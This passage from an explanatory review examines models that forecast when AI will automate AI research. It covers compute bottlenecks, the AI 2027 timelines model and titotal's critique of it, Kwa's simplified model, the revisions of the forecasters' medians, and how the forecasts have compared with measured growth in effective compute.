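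The equation may also not hold in a takeoff. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but research effort in a takeoff could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Under the equation, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

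Better software lets a company run more AI workers on the same computers, and it lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the weaker of these two effects decides whether progress accelerates. As long as people still have to do some of the tasks, extra AI workers soon stop helping, and progress depends on how quickly the share of tasks done by people shrinks. Most estimates of r measure the first effect, efficiency, so they could be accurate and still give the wrong answer about acceleration if that share shrinks slowly.

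### Whether research labour can replace computing power

The largest correction to r comes from counting the computing used for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI budgeted about $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries. Ho and Whitfill adjusted these figures for staff who don't do research and for pay in shares, and estimated that computing makes up roughly two thirds of research spending. If AI multiplies only the labour, and labour accounts for a third of research effort, r has to exceed 3 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for language models are all well below 3, and the top of the range based on papers is only slightly above it, at 3.2.

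This calculation assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can make up for scarce computers by adding researchers. If it is below 1, scarce computers eventually limit the project, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they measured how strongly companies responded by shifting from staff to computers. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing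 power.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so that progress depends on how many of those a company can afford. The largest models grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. With this equation, the same 27 observations gave an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

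| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | Could software alone cause an explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Yes, if r is above 1 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Only if ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Both estimates rest on weak data. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If the ratio stayed constant,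 its size doesn't affect the elasticity, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

People who expect a software explosion argue that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments of that size. Forethought adds that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's less optimistic equation, small experiments can be informative, but they have to grow along with the largest models. Better software then doesn't help, because it increases the effective computing power for experiments and for training by the same factor. The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments will keep predicting the behaviour of ever larger models.

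A shortage of computing power can also slow a takeoff without preventing it. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a substitution parameter, ρ, which is negative when scarce computers limit progress. If ρ is −0.2 and labour and computing matter equally at the start, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The table gives this maximum for other values of ρ under the same assumption.

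| ρ | Largest possible speed-up from unlimited research labour |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | About 100 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |

Davidson's article quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other. If the parameter for this dependence is −0.5, a year's progress would take three months, which is fast but perhaps manageable. At −0.2, it would take under two weeks. The AI Futures Model's median for the parameter is −0.15.

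A commenter objected that the ratio of research labour to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude. The commenter argued that if ρ were as low as −0.2, one of them should be a severe bottleneck by now, and neither is. Davidson found this persuasive evidence that ρ is closer to zero in the simple version of the equation, but weaker evidence if researchers need near-frontier experiments.

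### The curve that reaches infinity

In the AI 2027 timelines model, a great deal depends on how quickly the doublings of the time horizon get shorter. On the model's superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Its builders described this rule in words, and titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into an equation. With d for the length of each doubling relative to the one before, it is

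H(t) = H₀ × (1 − (1 − d)t / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln d)

where H₀ is the starting horizon of 15 minutes, T₀ is the first doubling time of 4.5 months, and d is 0.9. The bracket falls to zero after T₀ / (1 − d), which is 45 months whatever the starting horizon, and the horizon becomes infinite. When titotal entered a date in 2030, after the curve had passed infinity, the answer was a complex number.

Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years, about 80 times as long. The table shows how many months each threshold takes to reach, leaving out any speed-up from AI helping with research.

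| Each doubling is shorter by | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

On the exponential curve, the disagreement about the threshold shifts the forecast by more than two years. With the 10% rule it shifts the forecast by about eight months, and most of the uncertainty then comes from the 10% figure, which the original model used without a range. The caption of a graph in the AI 2027 scenario gave 15%, and with that figure the forecast would reach Lifland's threshold nine months earlier.

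Past data can't determine how much faster each doubling of AI time horizons will be than the last. METR's record of these horizons had only 11 points when titotal examined it. He fitted two curves with three adjustable parameters each, and the fits were nearly indistinguishable. In the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, and the horizon reaches infinity before 2030. The other curve, which he called "quadexp", speeds up more gently and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

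He then drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for trusting some of the data more than the rest. He endorsed none of them and didn't think they were equally likely.

| Curve | Reasoning | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Doublings shrink by 20% each time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's settings, including research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
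| New normal | The faster growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Progress soon levels off | Never | Never |

The mid-2026 dates have passed. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues described the best systems as completing AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. The other four curves remain unresolved.

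### The defence of superexponential growth

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked the six curves and accepted that a few noisy points can't show which one is right. In their *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they rely on two conceptual arguments and conclude that they should have given superexponential growth more weight than the original 45%.

Their main argument depends on METR measuring a task's length by the time it takes a person. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth in the horizon has to become faster than exponential at some point. METR's researchers made the same argument when they introduced the measure.

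Titotal thinks an infinite time horizon is absurd because it seems to require a task that takes a person forever. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that the AI only has to do whatever people can do, not solve problems of unlimited difficulty. They are right about the definition, but we can't infer from it when growth becomes faster than exponential. Growth could stay almost exponential until shortly before the AI overtakes people at long tasks. Lifland accepts that this is possible but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely.

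The other argument is that doubling the length of tasks requires fewer new skills as the tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires a lot of new specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly requires planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes on a larger scale. Titotal suspected the opposite for today's AI, which learns from huge numbers of examples. An amateur can finish many week-long jobs by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with experience, and there are far fewer examples of such jobs to learn from.

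Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in time horizon would be before he looked at what the answers implied. Comparing a jump from one hour to four hours with a jump from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing the jump in weeks with a jump from one year to four years gave about 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after 64 months with a d of 0.93 and after 15 months with a d of 0.7. Lifland didn't find a better curve of similar simplicity, so the AI Futures Model kept d constant, with a median of 0.92. By his estimates, the curve bends too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

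Lifland's best reply concerns the model's starting horizon, which a Reddit user had lowered from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Lifland argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get shorter as AI improves, a much weaker AI must be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. An AI that starts at 15 seconds needs about six extra doublings to reach 15 minutes. If the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the six before it would shorten from 8.5 months to 5, and together they would delay every later date by 40 months.

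This removes the absurd result but makes the model's dependence on recent data clearer. The forecast now requires an accurate doubling time at the current horizon, and researchers dispute that too. Lifland and Kokotajlo used 4.5 months and later moved to between 5.5 and 6 months.

### METR's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and d is the one that troubled METR most, because it could move the arrival of an AI able to do all coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's research note, doubted that anyone could define time horizon well enough to pin d down. His own eight-parameter model leaves time horizon out. It has two equations:

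dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The model divides L by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing contribute, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further gains in effective compute automate the rest.

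Kwa chose the parameter ranges partly from other models and partly by asking colleagues. The model starts from the assumption that in January 2026 software was improving about fivefold a year and AI could already do between 25% and 50% of the work. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of the work in 2032. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035.

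The sensitivity analysis showed that the date depends mostly on β and v. Kwa places 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. At the low end, going from 50% to 73% automation takes about 4.5 times as much effective compute, and at the high end about 67 times. By a rough calculation, if effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, the early-2026 rate, AI that starts with 37.5% of the work reaches 99% in three years at the low end and in more than eight at the high end. With 1/v in the middle of its range, starting at 25% rather than 50% delays reaching 99% by only a little over a year.

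The date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and difficulty also rises steeply. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

The simplified model is easier to criticise because its inputs, unlike d, have an everyday meaning. For example, people can ask researchers how much of their work AI does. The simplification also shows that some details of the larger model matter little. The AI Futures Model lets easy tasks substitute slightly for hard ones (ρ = −2), while Kwa allows no substitution. When AI does 99% of the work, this choice changes the effective amount of labour tenfold, but it changes research output by a factor of only about 1.6 because α is about 0.2.

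The simple model obscures the feedback loop at the centre of the takeoff debate. With α at 0.2 and no new computers, automating 99% of research multiplies research output by only about two and a half. Most of the growth in Kwa's simulations comes from the computers he assumes companies will keep buying. His finding that labour's share of research barely affects the date depends on the same assumption.

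In these equations, if almost all tasks are automated and the supply of computers has stopped growing, the labour available for each remaining task grows in proportion to S^v, and software progress accelerates only if α × v is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α × v is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so no draw of the parameters can produce an explosion from software alone. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions and left out research taste, so the result isn't evidence that such an explosion is unlikely.

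### What experiments could measure

Uplift studies measure how much faster people work with AI. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 / (1 − f), so a twofold speed-up means that AI does half the work. Uplift minus 1 is proportional to effective compute raised to the power v. One study therefore gives f, and two studies at different times give v.

Suppose one study finds an uplift of 1.5, and effective compute then grows tenfold. If a later study finds an uplift of 3, 1/v is about 1.7, near the fast end of Kwa's range. If the later study finds an uplift of 2, 1/v is about 3.3, and 99% automation arrives years later. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to tell a doubling of speed from a tripling, which seems within reach of a careful trial.

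Existing estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work are imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey put their speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview. Both figures are self-reported, and some of the difference may come from how the surveys were worded. A randomised trial that gave AI, or a more capable version of it, to only some researchers would remove much of that doubt.

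Cunningham and colleagues show how such a measurement could settle whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

1. the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which is r under another name;
2. the increase in research effort from a one-point rise in AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests;
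3. the number of points gained from a given improvement in software efficiency.

Progress sustains itself if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. The paper puts r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, and puts the third quantity at 6.5. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must then raise research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reported speed-ups, the paper estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is increasing.

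The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the other numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. This would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which AI has already passed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders grew 100-fold in six months.

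The paper's other method of estimating the productivity gain conflicts with the 9% figure. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. A 9% gain would require companies to spend 30% to 60% of their research budgets on running AI, but the paper describes the share as still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Either the engineers overstate their speed-up or the multiplier is out of date. Companies know the true share and could publish it, which would cost less than any trial.

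Tests in which AI works alone come closer to measuring performance on the hardest research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report that on optimisation problems, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but that they solve few complex debugging problems. These benchmark problems differ from the real work of training language models. A closer test would have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. A series of such tests could track how quickly AI takes over the work that people find hardest, but each would need a new discovery that the models hadn't read about.

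The dispute about computing power needs a different experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour as well, and suggest using AI workers to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

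Such trials would measure how well labour replaces computing power at ratios close to today's. After full automation, the number of researchers for each computer could be thousands of times higher, and no current trial can reproduce that. Estimating d at horizons of several years is similarly hard, because it requires tasks that take people years and an AI that can do some of them. Only a handful of companies have enough computing power to test whether small experiments predict results for the largest models, because the test requires training one of those models.

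## Whether dates and probability ranges claim too much precision

Modellers can give a range to a parameter they can't measure. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the ranges into a spread of dates, such as an 80% chance that a milestone arrives between 2027 and 2040. The runs share the same code and usually the same equations, so the spread doesn't account for the chance that the equations are wrong or omit something important, or that the code contains a mistake.

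Statisticians separate these kinds of uncertainty with a simple rule:

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' central dates

Running one model many times measures only the variance within that model. The median dates for a superhuman coder in the AI 2027 timelines model and the AI Futures Model, for example, are about five years apart. If each model had a standard deviation of 2.5 years, a forecast that weighted them equally would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 years, roughly 40% larger than either model's.

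Some simulations, such as the AI 2027 timelines model, use different growth curves in different runs, but this accounts only for uncertainty among the curves the forecasters chose. Titotal pointed out that the AI 2027 model had no terms for the supply of data, regulation or the number of talented researchers. He thought that even its wide ranges severely understated the uncertainty, and Lifland and Kokotajlo agree to some extent. One reader thought it more likely than not that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough. If someone gives that a 50% chance and expects the breakthrough to take many years, their probabilities for the next few years would be roughly half the model's.

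### Fixed and linked inputs

A range also becomes too narrow when a modeller enters a single value for something uncertain. Cotra's main calculation used a wide range for the computation needed to train transformative AI, but single values for how fast hardware gets cheaper, how fast software improves and how much developers spend. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, criticised the report for this in 2022.

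In the simplified version of her forecast, the computation available has to grow by a factor of 10^12. If it grows threefold a year and the requirement could be ten times higher or lower, the date is 23 to 27 years away. If the growth rate could also be anything from threefold to tenfold a year, the range widens to 11 to 27 years. Cotra published more aggressive and more conservative versions with other growth rates, but readers had to combine them themselves.

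Titotal found two fixed inputs in the AI 2027 timelines model. Every simulation started from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's data had error bars, and on the superexponential curve each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that a range for the starting horizon would have made little difference. They are right, because a twofold error in it moves the forecast date by only about four and a half months. The 10% figure mattered much more, and Lifland gave it a range in a June 2025 update.

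Ranges can also be too narrow if a simulation draws linked inputs independently. Suppose a forecast adds up six stages that each take seven months on average, with a standard deviation of three months. If the stages are independent, slow ones often offset fast ones, and the total averages 42 months with a standard deviation of about seven. If a shared cause, such as the supply of computing power, makes them all run early or late together, the standard deviation can reach 18 months.

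In December 2025, the AI Futures Project deliberately linked some of its model's inputs, including how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. Partly for this reason, early arrivals and fast takeoffs tend to occur together in its simulations. Research speed accelerates at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 takeoff model in 17% of all runs, and in about 35% of runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier arrival should go with faster takeoff, because if AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have accumulated a great deal of computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

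### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project's repeated forecast revisions show how far a median can move for reasons the simulated range doesn't cover.

| Date | Forecast | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 timelines model, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | |
| Later in 2025 | The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 | Mistakes fixed |
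| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | About 2032 | New equations |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | Late 2029 | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | Mid-2028 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | Slightly earlier | Little change |
| November 2026 | All the project's forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | New evidence |

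A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than an AI that could replace a company's coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher comes later still, because it must also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human.

Repairing the model moved the date from August 2027 to November 2029 and, according to the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. One mistake accounts for nine of the 27 months. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland meant to interpolate between these values using the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1), which gives a speed-up of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the speed-up itself, which gives 3.06, so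 AI helped with research much too early in the model. Every run contained the mistake, so sampling could not reveal it. Titotal noticed it when he ran the code backwards and found that AI had supposedly slowed research down in 2022.

With every parameter at its median, the AI Futures Model moved the date from January 2027, in the original model, to December 2031. The project attributes about two of these five years to a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can automate all coding. The original model had ignored diminishing returns and used the faulty interpolation. The project attributes about one more year to counting the computing power needed for experiments, and another to slower projected growth in computing and staff.

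New parameter values account for the remaining year. About 0.6 of it came from measured growth in time horizons, which was slower than Lifland's parameters predicted. The project says that remodelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before August 2027, compared with 50% in the old model.

News articles reported the longer forecasts, which the project thought readers were misunderstanding. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out that their personal median forecasts had moved gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also changed their website to show results from Kokotajlo's parameters by default instead of Lifland's. The model's headline date therefore depends on whose parameter guesses are the default.

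In response to new evidence, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had written in December that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines and would reconsider in a few months. His published median at the time therefore left out evidence he already had.

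In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift gave nearly the same date for full coding automation. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

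The agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and the full model uses the same projections of computing power for each. The project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his uplift parameters. Each method also gives a wide range of dates. If uplift minus 1 doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after a correction, the date is November 2027. If AI made engineers only 4% faster in August, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest possible value, the date is 2030.

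The forecasters were surprised again within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts using METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The forecasters convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive they had published in August, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

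All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. METR's report was the biggest influence on these forecasts. In one method, the forecasters kept the parameters and equations of the AI Futures Model and selected the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, including one based on Anthropic's own figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

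An outcome with a probability below 4% will sometimes happen by chance, but a range that was too narrow seems a more natural explanation, given how the earlier models failed. Alternatively, the speed-up may be smaller than 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same conversion means a speed-up from AI alone of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Choosing only the runs that match 1.7 treats an uncertain measurement as a fixed input. Few people can check the measurement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

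Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are updating too quickly. He had earlier written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings. In the AI Futures Model, going from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field is one more step of AI research. People who expect a longer wait often think this step depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. METR measured only the speed of AI research, so its findings can't settle that dispute. Filtering the model's runs can't test the structural assumption Tadepalli objects to, because every run contains it.

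### Adjusting the results by judgement

The forecasters don't treat a simulation's output as their final forecast. Lifland set his own median later than the median from the AI 2027 timelines model, and in December 2025 he adjusted the new model's results too.

| | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for full coding automation | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
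| Date with a 90% chance of having happened | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of superintelligence within a year after that | 26% | 30% |
| Chance within three years after that | 43% | 60% |

He moved the dates later mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, as the previous one had. He also thought a shortage of good training data, which the model leaves out, might slow progress. The adjustment was smaller than before because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly. He made his takeoff estimate faster because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because a company with a vast number of AI researchers could switch to research that needs less computing power.

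Lifland's reasons are sensible, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. He moved the median by about a year and a half, while rebuilding the model had recently moved it by about five years. The direction is also a guess. Unknown mistakes had made the AI 2027 model's dates too early, but that is weak evidence that unknown mistakes in a different model would do the same, and the surprise of November 2026 suggested the opposite.

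In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. In August 2026 Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered the probability that coding would be fully automated by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He also capped the length of takeoff in each run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI improving chip production. To allow for delays nobody has thought of, he gave each run a one-in-four chance of a takeoff lasting at least six months.

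Rules like these are as much a matter of opinion as Lifland's adjustments, but other people can apply them to their own simulations.

### Disputes about presentation

The AI 2027 forecast appeared alongside a popular story, with graphs and code, and titotal argued that this made it look far more rigorous than it was. One of his complaints was about the forecasters' preferred version of the timelines model, which began by estimating when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put the date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had chosen, which ran from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland.

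Titotal first wrote that the write-up omitted these ranges, and called this probably its clearest falsehood. The ranges were in a table he had overlooked. He corrected his article and apologised, but still thought readers would assume that the simulation used the fitted curve.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the write-up gave a reason for departing from the curve, and that two forecasters with different dates couldn't both have used the curve's output directly. They agreed that the write-up was unclear and added a sentence saying the forecasts were "informed by but not only derived from" the curve. They also basically agreed that this part of the model had no point, blamed a lack of time, and left it out of the next model. Lifland had widened his range because he thought the curve understated the uncertainty, so putting the curve into the simulation would have made his forecast look more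 precise. The write-up misled readers more about the source of the numbers than about their certainty.

It also claimed that changing the curve's highest possible score made little difference. The forecasters had tried limits from 1.75 to 2.25, all above 1.5, the score they used for the best human performance. With a limit of 1.4, AI would never have matched the best humans. The forecasters replied that their claim covered only the limits they had tested, and said so in a revised version.

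Titotal's other main complaint was about a graph in AI 2027 that showed METR's measurements with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in March 2027. None of the model's simulations had produced the curve. Lifland had meant to use a real simulation but ran out of time. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander later posted new AI results next to the curve as evidence for the forecast, though Kokotajlo said it was "way too early to call". When Lifland compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it wasn't representative. The team later also found a bug in the curve.

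Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the bug but thought that titotal exaggerated the problem. They argued that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulation, so new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if compared with a real simulation. This is correct for the simulations they compared, but they had chosen ones in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. The bug still matters because people can test a forecast only if they know what the model predicted.

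The date in the scenario also caused confusion. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. The median can be much later than the most likely year when some simulations take decades. In the Reddit user's test with a 15-nanosecond starting horizon, the median was 2035, about nine years after the most common date.

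Davidson and Houlden announced their paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion as forecasting "exactly how big" the explosion might be. A critic objected that the paper had almost no evidence about the physical limits that determine the size, and that most people who heard the headline would never read the caveats. Davidson said he had used "exactly" to distinguish the paper from earlier work on whether an explosion was possible at all. He removed the word and added a warning that the estimate of the limits involved "a fair amount of guesswork".

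Davidson defended the rest of the presentation. The paper described itself as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and rounded its results to one significant figure. An earlier draft had contained more caveats, but reviewers thought them excessive. The critic also objected to the amount of detail and statistics, given how little evidence there was. Another commenter compared it to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side length is known only to within 10%. Davidson answered that the simulation showed what his guesses implied, and that leaving it out would have made the reasoning harder to check. The critic's stronger point was that people who never see the reasoning could easily overestimate the evidence, which Davidson accepted.

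### The comparison with climate economics

Economists had a similar dispute about climate change. Integrated assessment models combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy, and governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Epoch AI calls GATE an integrated assessment model for AI automation, because it similarly links technical progress to investment and growth.

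Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that climate-economy models are "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and give a false impression of precision. His three criticisms all have close parallels in the dispute about takeoff. Some inputs are arbitrary but have huge effects, above all the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. The equations for damage from high temperatures have no basis in theory or data. And the models can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which he considered the most important question.

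Estimates of the cost of carbon emissions depend heavily on the discount rate. In 2010 a US government group ran three climate-economy models thousands of times at each of several rates. The average cost of a tonne emitted that year was about $5 at a rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%. The group published these results separately instead of averaging over the rates. Takeoff modellers could do the same with a disputed parameter such as r, giving one distribution of takeoff speeds for r above 1 and another for r below 1. A single combined distribution hides the fact that most of its spread may come from one unresolved question.

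Takeoff models have weaker evidence behind them than climate models in one respect. Physicists understand why carbon dioxide warms the planet and can check their calculations against long temperature records, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how effective compute turns into the ability to do research. The closest parallel in climate modelling is the damage equation, since economists have never observed a world five degrees warmer, just as AI researchers have never observed one in which AI does all the research. GATE's results have also had less influence on policy so far.

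Pindyck suggested that experts directly estimate a plausible range of catastrophic outcomes and their rough probabilities, as analysts had to do with the risk of nuclear war. For AI, direct estimates may be no more reliable than models. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These medians are 69 years apart, although the two milestones should arrive fairly close together.

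### Forecasts without numbers

Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but Lifland and Kokotajlo worry that it only hides a forecast people will act on anyway. Lifland told AXRP that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one gives people something specific to consider even if it is unlikely.

Titotal's article shows the problem with leaving out numbers. He declined to offer a forecast, but he wrote that he was confident a software-only singularity wouldn't work, meaning that AI couldn't keep accelerating its own progress without more computers. This is a strong forecast, given that Davidson and Houlden put the chance of accelerating progress at about 60%, and research taste alone is enough to produce it in 38% of the AI Futures Model's December 2025 simulations. Titotal could mean that the chance is 1% or 15%, and someone deciding how much to prepare for a fast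 takeoff would act very differently on the two.

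## How the forecasts have compared with events

The milestones in these forecasts have not happened yet, so nobody can say which date was right. But every model also includes assumptions about the years before its milestone, and people can compare these with measurements. Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's 2023 model have the longest records for this comparison.

### The growth of effective compute

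In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's and Davidson's models with figures Epoch AI had measured since 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, both models came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast computing would get cheaper. They left out the length of training runs, which companies also increased, and were badly wrong about algorithmic progress. The table gives yearly multiples, so 3 means threefold growth in a year.

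| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress makes up about three quarters of the gap.

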